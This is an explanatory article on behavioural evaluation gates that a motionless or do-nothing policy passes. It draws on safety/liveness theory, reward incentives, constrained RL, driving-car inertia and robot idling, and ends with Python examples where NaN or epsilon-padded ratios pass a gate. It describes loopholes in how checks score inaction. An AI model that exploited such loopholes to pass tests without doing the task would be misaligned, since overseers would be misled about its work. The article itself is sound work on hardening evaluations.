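# Designing behavioural evaluation gates that a do-nothing policy cannot pass

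## What an evaluation gate checks, and how a policy that does nothing passes it

A behavioural evaluation gate is a pass-or-fail test for an AI system or a robot. Engineers run the system on a set of trial tasks, measure its behaviour, and accept it only if every measurement is within a fixed limit. They might use a gate to decide whether to install new software on a warehouse robot, or whether to let a language model answer customers' emails. Many of the limits cap unwanted behaviour, such as wasted movement, collisions or needless messages. A system that does nothing produces none of these, so it can stay within every limit and pass.

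### Policies, episodes and thresholds

The engineers test a policy, which OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), defines as a rule that an agent uses to decide what actions to take. The rule may be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same situation, or stochastic, with the action depending partly on chance. The trained network that moves a robot arm is a policy, and so is a language-model agent, which is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, editing files or sending messages.

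An episode is one test run, from a set starting state until the policy succeeds, fails or runs out of time. A metric turns what happened in an episode into a number, which testers usually average over all episodes. A threshold is either a ceiling that number may not exceed or a floor it may not fall below. The gate is the set of metrics and thresholds, and a policy must meet every threshold to pass.

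Many testers measure behaviour as well as success, because two robots can finish the same job while one of them moves jerkily and takes twice as long. *RoboEval* (2025), a benchmark for two-armed robots, compared five policy architectures on eight tasks and recorded path length, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and time alongside success. The policy with the highest success rate led in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other metrics. Behavioural metrics therefore belong in a gate, but a gate that contains nothing else causes problems.

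One such metric is the contact count, the number of physical contacts in an episode. A gate must specify whether it counts necessary contacts, such as a gripper touching a part to lift it, or unwanted ones, such as an accidental knock against the table. Another is the output rate, the number of messages, commands or other outputs per unit of time, or per episode where episodes have a fixed maximum length. A third is the idle-motion ratio, the share of an episode that the robot spends on movement that serves no step of the task, such as hovering or retracing its path.

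This last metric appears to have no settled definition, and "idle" already has several other meanings in robotics. In *Nutty-based Robot Animation* (2019), idle motion is the blinking or gentle swaying that animators add to make a robot look alive. *An NMPC-ECBF Framework for Dynamic Motion Planning and Execution* (2023), which studies a robot helping a worker with a screwdriver task, uses idle time to mean waiting. When the robot did not predict the worker's movements, the worker was idle for 26.3% of the task and the robot for 7.1%. Elsewhere, "idle" describes a robot that has got stuck. Anyone who adds an idle-motion ceiling to a gate therefore has to define which movement counts as idle, for the numerator, and choose a denominator. Dividing by total movement gives no result when the arm never moves, whereas dividing by episode time always gives a number.

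### A gate for a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm must place one part in a tray within 60 seconds. Engineers run each candidate policy for 200 episodes and accept it if each of three averages is at or below its maximum. These figures are illustrative.

| Metric, averaged over 200 episodes | Ceiling | Working policy | Do-nothing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle-motion ratio, by episode time | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |
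| Unwanted contacts per episode | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Status messages per episode | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdict | | pass | pass |

The ceilings look reasonable. A ratio of 0.10 allows six seconds of wasted movement in a full-length episode. A ceiling of 0.20 contacts allows 40 contacts over the whole test, and the working policy makes 30. The working policy also sends 600 status messages, while the gate allows 1,000.

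The do-nothing policy takes no action, so in each of the 200 episodes the arm stays in its starting position for 60 seconds and no part reaches the tray. The policy uses none of its allowance on any metric, so it passes by a wider margin than the policy that works. An engineer who saw only the two columns of scores would probably choose it as the more careful policy. Each of its passes is vacuous, meaning that the policy meets the threshold only because the behaviour being measured never occurs. The table doesn't record whether parts reached the tray, so a repaired gate would have to count them as well.

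*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a language-model agent that received full credit for an empty submission. The agent was being tested on WildClawBench, a set of test tasks for agents, and had to summarise a chapter of a book. It read the chapter file and stopped. The paper classes this as a structural failure of the evaluator and found no attempt by the agent to exploit it. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

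### Why ceilings alone admit inaction

The robot example is an instance of a general argument. Let a gate have metrics *m*₁ to *m*ₖ with ceilings *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, and let it accept a policy π when *m*ᵢ(π) ≤ *c*ᵢ for every *i*. Suppose that no metric can be negative and that only action can raise one above zero. The do-nothing policy then scores zero on every metric. Every usable ceiling is at least zero, because no policy could meet a negative one, so the gate accepts the do-nothing policy.

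This argument holds whatever the ceilings' values, so tightening them cannot help. If all three ceilings in the robot gate are halved, to 0.05, 0.10 and 2.5, the working policy fails every condition and the do-nothing policy still passes them all. Stricter ceilings reject more working policies without rejecting any that stand still. The do-nothing policy would also pass a fourth ceiling, such as one on jerk.

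Zero is also the lowest possible score, so no policy can beat the do-nothing policy on any of these metrics, or on any weighted sum of them with positive weights. Ranking candidates or tuning them automatically to minimise these scores therefore favours inaction. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a method for choosing language models for particular business applications, warn that a metric may reward the wrong behaviour when it is used for optimisation. They run a check with a null agent, one that does nothing, before optimising against any metric.

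These metrics can still be useful. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) computed 67 metrics on recorded episodes and looked for any that tracked how often a checkpoint (a saved version of a policy) succeeded on the real robot. Five could rank checkpoints within one family of policies on the step of inserting a part: mean speed, path length, path-length ratio, jerk and spectral power. All five were computed on the predicted path of the robot's hand, and all are low when that path is short, direct and smooth. They correlated so strongly with one another (between 0.82 and 0.99) that they amounted to a single smoothness score. A low score was a good sign among policies that all attempted the insertion, but an arm that never moved would have a speed and a path length of zero and would score better than every checkpoint that worked. Setting a maximum for all five metrics would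 catch it no better than setting a maximum for one.

The argument assumes that only action raises the metrics, which is sometimes false. A person may walk into a motionless arm, and this counts as an unwanted contact. Inaction can also raise average completion time. If testers record a timed-out episode as the full 60 seconds, the do-nothing policy scores 60 and fails any lower ceiling. Whether a ceiling can catch a do-nothing policy therefore depends on whether standing still makes that metric worse, which can differ from one ceiling to the next.

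### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, held that to show a program made of several simultaneous processes is correct, one must prove two essentially different types of property, safety and liveness. Safety means that something will not happen, and liveness means that something must happen. For an ordinary program that takes an input and returns an answer, safety means that it never stops with a wrong answer and liveness means that it does stop, so a program that loops forever satisfies safety but not liveness.

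"Safety" here is a technical term that covers any prohibition, whether what it forbids is harmful or trivial. In Lamport's first worked example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most *b* of them, and a consumer takes them out. The property to prove is that the number of messages in the buffer, *n*, always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*, so that the producer never overfills the buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. The buffer starts empty, so if neither process ever runs, *n* stays at zero and the property always holds. Lamport notes that runs in which the same process gets every turn do not affect safety, but that a proof of liveness has to exclude them.

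*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states the liveness requirement for a lift as eventually going to every floor where someone called it. A lift that stays at the ground floor with its doors shut never travels with them open, but it fails the liveness requirement because it never answers a call.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned these informal ideas into definitions. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has stopped simply repeats its last state, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property *P* is a safety property if every violation happens at some identifiable point and is beyond repair from then on:

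- for every execution σ outside *P*, there is a number *i* such that the first *i* states of σ, followed by any continuation whatever, lie outside *P*.

It is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

- for every finite sequence of states α, there is a continuation β such that α followed by β lies in *P*.

"Never knock anything over" is a safety property because once an arm has knocked over a bottle, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Eventually place the part" is a liveness property because even an arm that has stood still for an hour might place the part in the next minute.

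Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let *Q* be the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and let *L* contain every execution except those in *Q* but outside *P*. Then *L* is a liveness property, and the intersection of *Q* and *L* is exactly *P*. The robot arm's full task divides the same way into a prohibition on knocking anything over before the part is in the tray and a demand that the part be put there.

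The faulty gate checks only that the policy avoids prohibited behaviour, not that it accomplishes anything. For example, it allows up to 40 unwanted contacts during the test, and the arm fails at the 41st whatever it does afterwards. As Lampson (2020) writes in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec," so a policy that does nothing passes this gate.

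### What a timed test can establish

Adding "the arm must eventually place the part" to the gate would not help, because a test has to end. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses what an observer can conclude from a finite beginning of an execution. In the logic it studies, a statement counts as true once every possible continuation would satisfy it, counts as false once none would, and otherwise has no verdict yet. An observer can refute "the bad state never occurs" as soon as the bad state occurs, but can never finish confirming it. One good state confirms "a good state eventually occurs", but no amount of waiting refutes it. The arm's eventual success is therefore still undecided after sixty seconds of stillness, and waiting longer while it stayed still would not settle the question.

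A deadline removes the difficulty, because "the part is in the tray within 60 seconds" can be decided after 60 seconds at the latest. *Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems* (2020) applies the same idea to programs that run across several computers. Its checker starts a timer when it observes one event and reports a violation if a second event does not follow within a set time. According to the paper, checking liveness on finite runs comes down to checking safety and adding timeouts. This bounded form of liveness is stricter than the original. A policy that reliably places the part in the 61st second satisfies "eventually" but fails every episode of the timed test, so the choice of 60 seconds has to be justified.

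A missed deadline cannot be repaired, so a deadline is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, and Lampson accordingly classes "a result within two seconds" as safety. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains this classification by the fact that time advances whether or not the system acts. Inaction can therefore violate a safety property, and Lampson's line about code that does nothing holds only for specifications without a clock. Lampson adds that once a specification includes real time, the clock ticks and the code always does something. For a gate designer, the practical difference matters more than the label. A motionless arm can stay within a limit on its own knocks for as long as the test lasts, but it misses a 60-second deadline every time.

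### Doing nothing, failing and waiting

A tray can be empty at the end of an episode because the policy never acted, or because it reached for the part and dropped it. Dropping the part shows that the policy is incapable, which is a different fault and needs a different remedy. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, policies whose predictions jittered from frame to frame traced long, jerky paths, and the robot hovered and missed the socket. A policy like that would accumulate idle motion on the three-ceiling gate, and quite possibly unwanted contacts, so the gate would probably reject it. The same gate would accept a policy that never acted, even though neither policy had placed a part.

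Real policies often fall somewhere between the two. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes robots that get stuck repeating small movements when they come near a state that requires precise actions. On ALOHA, a suite of two-armed manipulation tasks, 84.9% of one policy's failed episodes contained such idling, compared with 3.5% of a comparison policy's. A failure rate alone would not show that difference. An idle-motion metric might also miss it if it ignores movement below some minimum speed, because a trembling arm would then count as still and score zero.

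Inaction can also be correct. A robot that loads a machine tool has to wait while the machine cuts, and an arm should halt when a hand enters its workspace. An agent that lacks the authority to approve a refund should pass the customer to a person. Such a system stops because the situation requires it and resumes when the situation changes. A do-nothing policy would have stayed still regardless, but the two may produce identical records for that one episode.

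Constant inaction can result from how a test is set up, so it doesn't always show that a policy learned nothing. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) studies controllers that decide when a tool-using agent should act and when it should step back. In a supplementary test on retail and airline tasks, the controllers chose to abstain and hand over at all 6,771 decisions. The test environment scored a simulation only if it ended because the agent or the user stopped, and the researchers had cut their simulated branches short. Handing over was the only action that ended an episode by itself and so qualified for a score. The paper attributes the pattern to this truncation, while conceding that the obvious reading is that the controllers had learned nothing. It concludes that the result is no evidence either way on whether they could choose well.

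## How trained policies come to stop doing the task

Both of the usual training methods, reinforcement learning and imitation learning, can produce a do-nothing policy by accident. If the penalties for mistakes are large enough, doing nothing earns the most reward, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning may stop attempting the task. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, including the moments when the demonstrator waited or hesitated. The policy may then work normally until it reaches a situation like one where the demonstrator paused, which can happen at the very start.

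### When waiting pays better than trying

Suppose the robot arm earns 1 for placing the part in the tray, loses *c* if it tries and fails, and gets 0 if it never tries. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected reward is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 4, the arm has to succeed more than 80% of the time before trying is worthwhile. At *p* = 0.5, an attempt is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 and waiting is worth 0, so training that maximises reward pushes the policy towards waiting. The same inequality applies to a language model that loses more for a wrong answer than for declining to answer.

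Waiting may be correct here. If dropping a part is really four times as bad as placing one is good, an arm that drops half its parts should stay still. But the designer may have chosen the penalty only to discourage carelessness, without working out how often the arm must succeed for trying to be better than waiting.

The success rate also changes during training. Suppose the arm succeeds 5% of the time at first and would succeed 95% of the time with enough practice. Each attempt is then worth −3.75 at the start and would eventually be worth 0.75. The policy may learn to stop trying long before it nears the 80% success rate at which attempts break even, and once it tries less often it has less experience to improve from. The penalty can therefore prevent the policy from ever learning the task, even though it wouldn't deter a policy that was already skilled.

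Penalties on effort make this worse because successful attempts incur them too. If each attempt incurs an energy penalty of *e*, the required success rate rises to (*c* + *e*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 4 and *e* = 0.5 it is 90%, and once *e* reaches 1 even a perfect policy gains nothing by acting. Contact penalties can have the same effect if they cover contacts the task needs. If an arm must touch the part once to lift it and is penalised 1 for every contact, its net reward for a flawless placement is zero.

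Designers can also penalise waiting. If a timed-out episode carries a penalty of *t*, the required success rate falls to (*c* − *t*)/(1 + *c*). With *t* = 2 it is 40%, so the policy that succeeds half the time now scores better by trying (−1.5 on average) than by waiting (−2). If the penalty for a timeout equals the penalty for a failure, any chance of success makes trying better than waiting. This removes the incentive to stand still but also encourages a policy with a 1% chance of success to go ahead, however much damage a failure does.

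### Safety limits in reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and harm separate. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected harm, such as the number of collisions, stays within a limit. Unlike a gate that only limits harm, this objective also rewards doing the task, so doing nothing isn't the best solution if some policy is both safe and useful. Algorithms can still settle on doing nothing because of the way they search.

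Many constrained reinforcement learning methods subtract a multiple λ of the cost from the reward, raising λ when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that this goes wrong when the limit is zero, because cost can't fall below zero and so λ can never decrease. For example, if a robot arm's typical attempt earns 0.7 and causes 0.15 unwanted contacts, trying is better than waiting only while λ is below about 4.7. If early clumsiness pushes λ past that value, waiting becomes the better option and remains so, since λ never comes back down.

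Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a later variant, C-TRPO, can fail in a different way. When a policy exceeds its cost limit and a single update can't bring it back under, they switch to a recovery phase that ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible. Wagner and colleagues prove on a small example that this can trap a policy. In everyday terms, a robot stands outside a room where one action earns a reward safely and another may do damage. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. An untrained robot sometimes takes the harmful one, so entering adds to its expected cost, and CPO's updates never make it more likely to enter. If it starts out entering 10% of the time, it can never earn more than a tenth of the available reward.

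They then compared ten existing methods with their own, SB-TRPO, on simulated robots, setting the existing methods' cost limit to zero. Each method was trained in five runs of 20 million steps. In the results below, Hopper is a one-legged robot with a speed limit, and Car Goal is a navigation task with hazards to avoid. In the reward column, any episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
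|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | C-TRPO | 100% | 4.2 |
| Hopper | CPO | 100% | 880 |
| Hopper | SB-TRPO | 100% | 860 |
| Car Goal | C-TRPO | 89% | −1.9 |
| Car Goal | CPO | 82% | −0.73 |
| Car Goal | SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 |

A gate that checked only for violations couldn't separate the three Hopper policies, although one of them gets about 1/200 of the reward the others get. On Car Goal, the gate would favour C-TRPO despite its negative reward. CPO's good result on Hopper shows that a recovery phase doesn't always ruin a policy. The reward figures don't show what the weak policies were doing. A hopper would stay under the speed limit whether it fell over immediately or stood still, and a policy that produced either behaviour would be degenerate.

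SB-TRPO avoids a recovery phase by requiring only part of the cost reduction available at each update (75% in these experiments) and using the remaining freedom to improve reward. That seems to have kept its policies doing the task, but about a third of its Car Goal episodes contained a violation. When Wagner and colleagues instead raised the older methods' cost limit from 0 to 15, those methods became less safe on the easier tasks without gaining much reward. On the harder tasks, they gained a modest amount of reward but became clearly less safe.

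*PACT* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes policies drifting into "safe-but-unproductive regions" during training. Two of the methods it tested started with moderate success and then fell to almost none. As a policy moved towards safe behaviour, it spent more time in states where it made no progress on the task, and experience from those states couldn't restore the lost skill. The paper calls the decline effectively irreversible. One method held up better because a safe teacher policy intervened at the end of each trial and supplied examples of useful behaviour. Teams that train policies under safety constraints should therefore track task success throughout, because further training may not restore a policy that has collapsed.

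### Why a car that stops may not start again

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a failure in simulated cars trained this way, known as the inertia problem. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and produced steering, throttle and brake signals. It needed the speed to judge whether to accelerate or slow down. But in the recordings, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary a moment later, so the network can learn to apply no throttle whenever the speed is zero.

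The recordings contain ten frames per second, so a 30-second wait at a red light supplies about 300 frames of a stationary car with no throttle and perhaps three or four in which it pulls away. A network that ignored the light and never accelerated from rest would match the expert on about 99% of those frames. When the network drives, its own output determines the next speed reading. It stops at the light, reads a speed of zero and applies no throttle, so the next reading is also zero. When the light turns green, the image changes but the speed reading doesn't, so the car doesn't move.

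To measure this, Codevilla and colleagues built a benchmark called NoCrash in the CARLA driving simulator. Each car had to reach a destination within a time limit without a serious collision. They ran 25 routes at each of three traffic levels, both in the town and weather used for training and in new ones. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an automated driver with full knowledge of the simulated world, so poor human driving can't explain the results. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stayed still, without using the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

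The share of episodes that ended this way grew with the amount of training data. Codevilla and colleagues show the shares only on a graph, but they also list timeouts, a broader category that includes inertia failures. These are the figures for the new town in new weather:

| Outcome | Empty roads, 10 hours of data | Empty roads, 100 hours | Regular traffic, 10 hours | Regular traffic, 100 hours |
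|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination | 90.7% | 55.3% | 56.7% | 42.7% |
| Collided | 5.3% | 2.7% | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| Timed out | 4.0% | 42.0% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

With ten times as much data, the car collided less but also reached its destination less often. A gate that only capped collisions would have favoured the worse policy on both kinds of road. The pattern didn't hold on empty roads in the new town in familiar weather, where timeouts fell from 12.7% to 7.7%. Codevilla and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the data, because more hours in a single town mostly add more examples of the most common situations, including waiting.

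The random seed, which controls the starting weights and the order of the training examples, also affected the policy's behaviour. Of two networks trained with the same data and settings but different seeds, one had more collisions, while the other timed out more and tended to stop even when nothing threatened it. One network passing a gate is therefore weak evidence that the next one trained the same way will pass.

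To fix this, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose the controls. It then had to learn visual signs of motion, such as free road ahead, and depended less on the speed reading. Some cars still got stuck. In the new town and weather, the change raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

These are 2019 results from one simulator, and later designs reduced the problem considerably. In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) added a first stage that decides whether the car should stop or go, trained on labels giving the reason for each stop (a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle). Using the same 8-second rule, they found that inertia failures on empty roads in the training conditions fell from 17% with a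 single-stage version to 1% with the full design. They also report a fall from 40% to 8% in new weather, but this doesn't fit their breakdown of outcomes, in which only 28% of the single-stage version's episodes failed for any reason. The breakdown gives timeout rates of 20% and 4%, so the improvement was probably real, but the rates were probably lower than reported.

Cultrera and colleagues also looked at 50 episodes in which their improved car still got stuck at traffic lights. For cars stuck at a green light, they took the part of the image the network attended to and searched the training data for the closest matches. In 56% of cases the matches contained a red light, and in another 18% a pedestrian crossing. Many of these cars probably stopped because the network mistook the scene for one with a red light, where stopping would have been correct. The 8-second rule counts these stops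 as inertia failures, although fixing them requires better vision rather than a weaker link between speed and throttle.

### Robot arms that hesitate

Robot arms trained by imitation can freeze for much the same reason. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, recorded a person operating a low-cost arm to put a green ball in a basket, then trained several policies on the recordings. In each demonstration, the operator paused, typically for 2.8 seconds, before moving. One of the policies, Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from a random sequence, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 episodes. After Cowling cut the opening pauses from the same demonstrations and retrained the policy, it failed to start in 15 of 150. Because the demonstrations were otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that the pauses caused most of the freezing.

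The idle openings didn't affect every policy equally. SmolVLA, a small model pretrained on other robots' data, never started in 47% of its episodes. ACT, which Cowling trained from scratch with the idle openings left in, succeeded in 37 of 40 episodes once it had 100 demonstrations. One possible reason is that ACT carries out 100 steps before looking again, which takes 3.3 seconds at 30 steps per second and is long enough to get past a typical idle opening. Diffusion Policy looks again after 0.8 seconds, when the arm is still in its starting position. This can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5, another pretrained policy, carries out 50 steps at a time, as SmolVLA does, and its better-performing version succeeded in 130 of 200 episodes. All these results come from one arm and one task, and Cowling ran the main tests in dimmer light than the demonstrations.

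Demonstrators also pause mid-task, often just before a difficult movement. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, the source of the earlier 84.9% figure for failures containing idling, examines what happens when policies copy those pauses. It defines idling as a run of more than *T* consecutive states in which the robot's joints move less than a threshold ε from one state to the next. It measures this movement with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the joint positions.

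The researchers chose ε and *T* separately for each system. For the main policy in the simulated two-armed tasks, they compared successive blocks of 20 steps and required a total joint change below 0.06 for 8 steps. A diffusion policy moved more consistently even when it was stuck, so they required a change below 0.02 between adjacent actions for 200 steps. On a real three-fingered hand, they measured changes in the predicted actions instead of the joints. The percentages depend on these choices, so comparing them across systems is risky. Each percentage is the share of failed episodes that contained idling at some point, so the percentages don't establish that idling caused each failure.

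The researchers sampled the policy's actions and found that their variance averaged 0.00038 in idle states and 0.0023 in other states, about six times higher. This supports the explanation that a stuck policy repeats one useless action, rather than switching rapidly between several that cancel out. Waiting for such a policy to try something different is therefore unlikely to work.

To reduce idling, the researchers removed actions whose change fell below 0.0015 from the training data and made the policy carry out 40 steps at a time instead of 20. This produced the comparison policy mentioned earlier, whose failures rarely contained idling, but filtering of this kind often made overall performance worse, even after extensive tuning. Small actions are common in the parts of a task that need precision, such as lining up a peg with a hole, so a filter that removes pauses also removes some of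 the careful adjustments. Cowling's trimming avoided this risk because it removed only the stretch before the task began. Carrying out 40 steps without new observations also makes the policy slower to correct errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the performance loss came from the filter alone.

The researchers had more success when they left the pauses in and nudged a stuck robot back towards its starting position. This raised average success in the simulated tasks by 4.4 percentage points. On the real hand, which had to insert a connector into a socket, the rate of full insertion rose by 15 to 35 points, though each method had only 20 trials. A policy can idle even when its training data contains no pauses, as the hand's did after learning from an expert policy in simulation. The paper attributes this idling to differences between the simulation and the real world, and to sensors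 that couldn't distinguish similar states.

A policy can also stall between steps it can perform separately. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 500 stalled states from two policies attempting long kitchen tasks in simulation. They defined a stall as 320 steps in which no subgoal, such as picking up a mug, changed status, so a stalled arm could still be moving. When the policies continued from these states, 97% of runs made no progress in the next 320 steps, although the same policies passed 79% and 86% of single-skill tests. Replacing the overall instruction with the correct next step made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete the next subgoal, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. Rewording the original instruction made little difference.

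Tao and colleagues conclude that the policies had the skill and needed only to be told the next step. But their figures imply a rise from only about 3% to about 13% with the right instruction, so most of the stalled policies stayed stuck. Their explanation probably fits only some stalls. Where it does fit, a gate that tests each skill separately can miss a policy that stops partway through the full job.

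### Total stops, partial stops and broken equipment

Some policies never act during an episode, while others stop for part of it. Cowling distinguished arms that never started from arms that started late, which matters because a late starter may still finish in time. Average stationary time can hide this difference. Two policies could each be stationary for an average of 30 seconds in a 60-second test, even if one pauses for half of every episode and still places every part, while the other works without a break in half the episodes and never moves in the rest. Engineers need per-episode records to tell them apart.

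An arm can also stand still because its software has crashed or its connection has dropped. From across the room this looks the same as learned inaction, but retraining won't repair a cable. Cowling logged the commands sent to the arm as well as its joint positions, and the logs show that the policy itself was holding the arm still. The same comparison would separate the main possibilities on most robots:

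| What the log contains | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| New commands to hold the current position | Learned inaction, a correct wait, or faulty sensor input |
| New commands to move, but no movement | Motor fault, emergency stop, or lost connection to the arm |
| No new commands | Crashed policy, or lost connection between the policy and the logger |

Engineers should record commands as they leave the policy, because some motor controllers keep repeating the last command after a connection drops. They should also record when each camera image was taken. If the camera has frozen, a sound policy may hold still because nothing in its input has changed. Engineers can also restart the equipment and repeat the episode from the same starting state. A policy that has learned to stop there will usually stop again, whereas a dropped connection probably won't recur at the same moment.

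## Checking what each metric reports when nothing happens

A team can find many of a gate's weak limits before running any episodes by working out what a do-nothing policy would score on each metric. Such a policy would meet some of the limits. Other limits apply to metrics that have no value when nothing happens, so the verdict depends on how the code handles a missing value.

### The zero-activity table

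The team goes through these steps for every metric:

1. Write the metric as a formula, including its denominator and the episodes it covers.
2. Work out its value for a motionless, silent policy. Anything the policy causes is zero, but time still passes and people still move around.
3. Note whether the limit is a ceiling or a floor.
4. Compare the value with the limit and record a pass, a fail or "undefined", which covers any formula that divides zero by zero or averages an empty list.

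The table below applies this check to the robot arm from the earlier example and adds several common metrics. The do-nothing policy runs for 200 episodes of 60 seconds, or 3.33 hours, while a person works 1.5 metres away. All the limits are illustrative.

| Metric | Value at zero activity | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contacts per episode | 0/200 = 0 | at most 0.20 | pass |
| Unwanted contacts per hour | 0/3.33 = 0 | at most 12 | pass |
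| Unwanted contacts per part placed | 0/0 | at most 0.20 | undefined |
| Idle-motion ratio, by episode time | 0/60 = 0 | at most 0.10 | pass |
| Idle-motion ratio, by total movement | 0/0 | at most 0.10 | undefined |
| Mean jerk, in m/s³ | 0 | at most 4 | pass |
| Smoothness, as 1/(1 + mean jerk) | 1 | at least 0.2 | pass |
| Jerk relative to peak speed | 0/0 | any ceiling | undefined |
| Minimum distance to a person | 1.5 m | at least 0.5 m | pass |
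| Contacts with the part per episode | 0 | at least 1 | fail |
| Status messages per episode | 0 | at most 5 | pass |
| Status messages per episode | 0 | at least 1 | fail |
| Average completion time, successful episodes only | 0/0 | at most 45 s | undefined |
| Average completion time, timeouts counted as 60 s | 60 s | at most 45 s | fail |

Half of the fourteen limits accept the do-nothing policy and only three reject it. The other four give no defined result.

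Counting contacts per hour instead of per episode doesn't help, because time passes whether or not the arm moves. It can even penalise a policy that works. A ceiling of 12 contacts per hour matches 0.20 per episode only if episodes last the full 60 seconds, and a working policy finishes many of them early. If it makes 30 contacts in 200 episodes that average 40 seconds, the total time is 2.22 hours and it fails with a rate of 13.5 per hour. A slower policy that made the same 30 contacts but used the full 60 seconds each time would pass with a rate of 9 per hour.

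Contacts per part placed is a better measure of care, since it doesn't improve when a policy works less. Suppose the working policy stopped trying in half its episodes. It would make about 15 contacts instead of 30, halving its contacts per episode, but it would also place about half as many parts, so its contacts per part would stay roughly the same. The metric is misleading or undefined only when very little happens. A policy that places no parts gets 0/0, and one that places a single part in 200 episodes without knocking anything gets 0/1, a perfect score. The gate therefore needs a minimum number of parts placed, as well as correct handling of the zero denominator.

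In practice, the ratio of idle motion to total movement may not be exactly 0/0, because joint sensors register small fluctuations even when an arm is at rest. If the software counts these as movement, all of the movement is idle, so the ratio is 1 and the policy fails. If the software filters them out, the ratio is undefined. A small change to the filter could therefore change whether the same policy passes.

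Converting jerk into a smoothness score, where higher is better, changes the gate's threshold from a maximum to a minimum, but a motionless arm still gets the best possible score. Some smoothness measures divide jerk by a power of the arm's peak speed so that fast and slow movements can be compared fairly. These measures are undefined for a motionless arm, because its jerk and peak speed are both zero.

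Minimum distance is another floor that an arm can meet without doing anything. An arm that starts 1.5 metres from a person and never moves will stay 1.5 metres away if the person keeps still, but if the person leans over the tray, the distance shrinks and the arm may fail. The minimum distance recorded for an idle arm therefore depends partly on what people near it do.

This dependence can be strong. In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained robots to cross a simulated crowd of 20 people in a 12-metre square. In their main tests the people didn't react to the robot, so someone would probably have walked into a robot that stood still. In a version where people steered around the robot, a motionless one might hardly have collided at all. Among robots that did move, those trained with people who avoided them collided in 0.9% of episodes in the same conditions, but in 49.5% when people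 ignored them. Such figures can't be worked out on paper, so for metrics that depend on other people's movements, the team has to put a motionless robot in the same crowd and measure.

### Floors that useless activity can meet

A floor above zero rejects a policy that does nothing, but it may accept one that does something pointless. Suppose the gate requires at least one contact with the part per episode. An arm that drops onto the part after one second and rests against it for the remaining 59 meets this floor. If the arm starts out touching the part, it doesn't have to move.

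The way the software counts contacts can make this worse. If it records a contact at every time step, 100 times per second, an arm that rests on the part for 59 seconds registers 5,900 contacts, which would meet almost any floor. Counting only the start of each contact reduces the count to one, which still meets a floor of one.

A policy can also meet a minimum output rate by repeating filler. One that sends "working" every 15 seconds sends four messages per episode, which satisfies both a floor of 1 and the existing ceiling of 5. The two limits restrict the number of messages but not their content. For each floor in the table, it is worth writing down the least useful behaviour that would meet it.

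### How an undefined value becomes a pass

An undefined metric ought to stop the test, and sometimes it does. In Python, a programming language common in evaluation work, dividing zero by zero with ordinary numbers halts the program with an error. The trouble often starts when someone prevents that error by adding a tiny number to the denominator:

```python
idle = 0.0      # seconds of idle motion
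moving = 0.0    # seconds of any motion
ratio = idle / (moving + 1e-9)    # 0.0, which passes
```

The program no longer halts, but it now gives a motionless arm the best possible score.

Numerical libraries often return a special value called NaN, short for "not a number", and carry on. Python's *closes bpo-28955*, a change to the language's official reference, states that any ordered comparison between a number and NaN is false. An ordered comparison is one that asks which of two values is larger. If a gate rejects policies whose ratio is above 0.10, a ratio of NaN therefore passes:

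```python
ratio = float("nan")

if ratio > 0.10:
    verdict = "fail"
else:
    verdict = "pass"    # this line runs
```

An engineer could instead have written the condition for passing, `ratio <= 0.10`. That comparison is also false for NaN, so the policy would have failed. The two versions return the same result for every ordinary number, so a colleague reviewing the code could easily miss the difference. Most other languages handle NaN the same way because they follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

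The official reference once wrongly listed `x != x` as false when x is NaN. Gamble (2019), in *Incorrect description of != involving NaN operands*, pointed out that it is true. This means `x != x` can detect NaN, although Python's `math.isnan` function is easier to read.

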